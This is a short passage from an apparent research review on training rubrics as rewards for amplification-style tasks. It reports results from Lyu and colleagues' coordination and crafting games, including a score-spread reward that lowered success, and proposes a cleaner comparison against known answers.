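On the coordination games, untrained rubrics did about as well as the baseline, without any outside judgments of subtasks. This is encouraging for tasks whose parts nobody can check. However, the games still checked whether the whole task had succeeded, and Lyu and colleagues did not compare this version with one trained only on that final result. The rubrics may therefore have contributed little until outside checks improved them.

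The researchers also tried adding a reward that needed no outside checks. It favoured rubrics that gave different attempts widely different scores, on the theory that a good rubric should distinguish between them. Average success in the crafting game fell from 74.8% to 65.8%, lower than with untrained rubrics. Good rubrics tend to spread scores widely, but a bad rubric can do this too while giving the high scores to failed attempts, just as networks trained to give consistent answers can be consistently wrong.

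Lyu and colleagues suggest future work on tasks whose final result cannot be checked exactly, which are the tasks Christiano and colleagues designed amplification for. None of these three studies trains a model, without correct answers or an outside check, to give in one step the answers that its copies produced together. A closer test would use language questions with known answers, as in 2018. Researchers would train one model on combined subanswers and another on the correct answers, then use the correct answers to compare the two.
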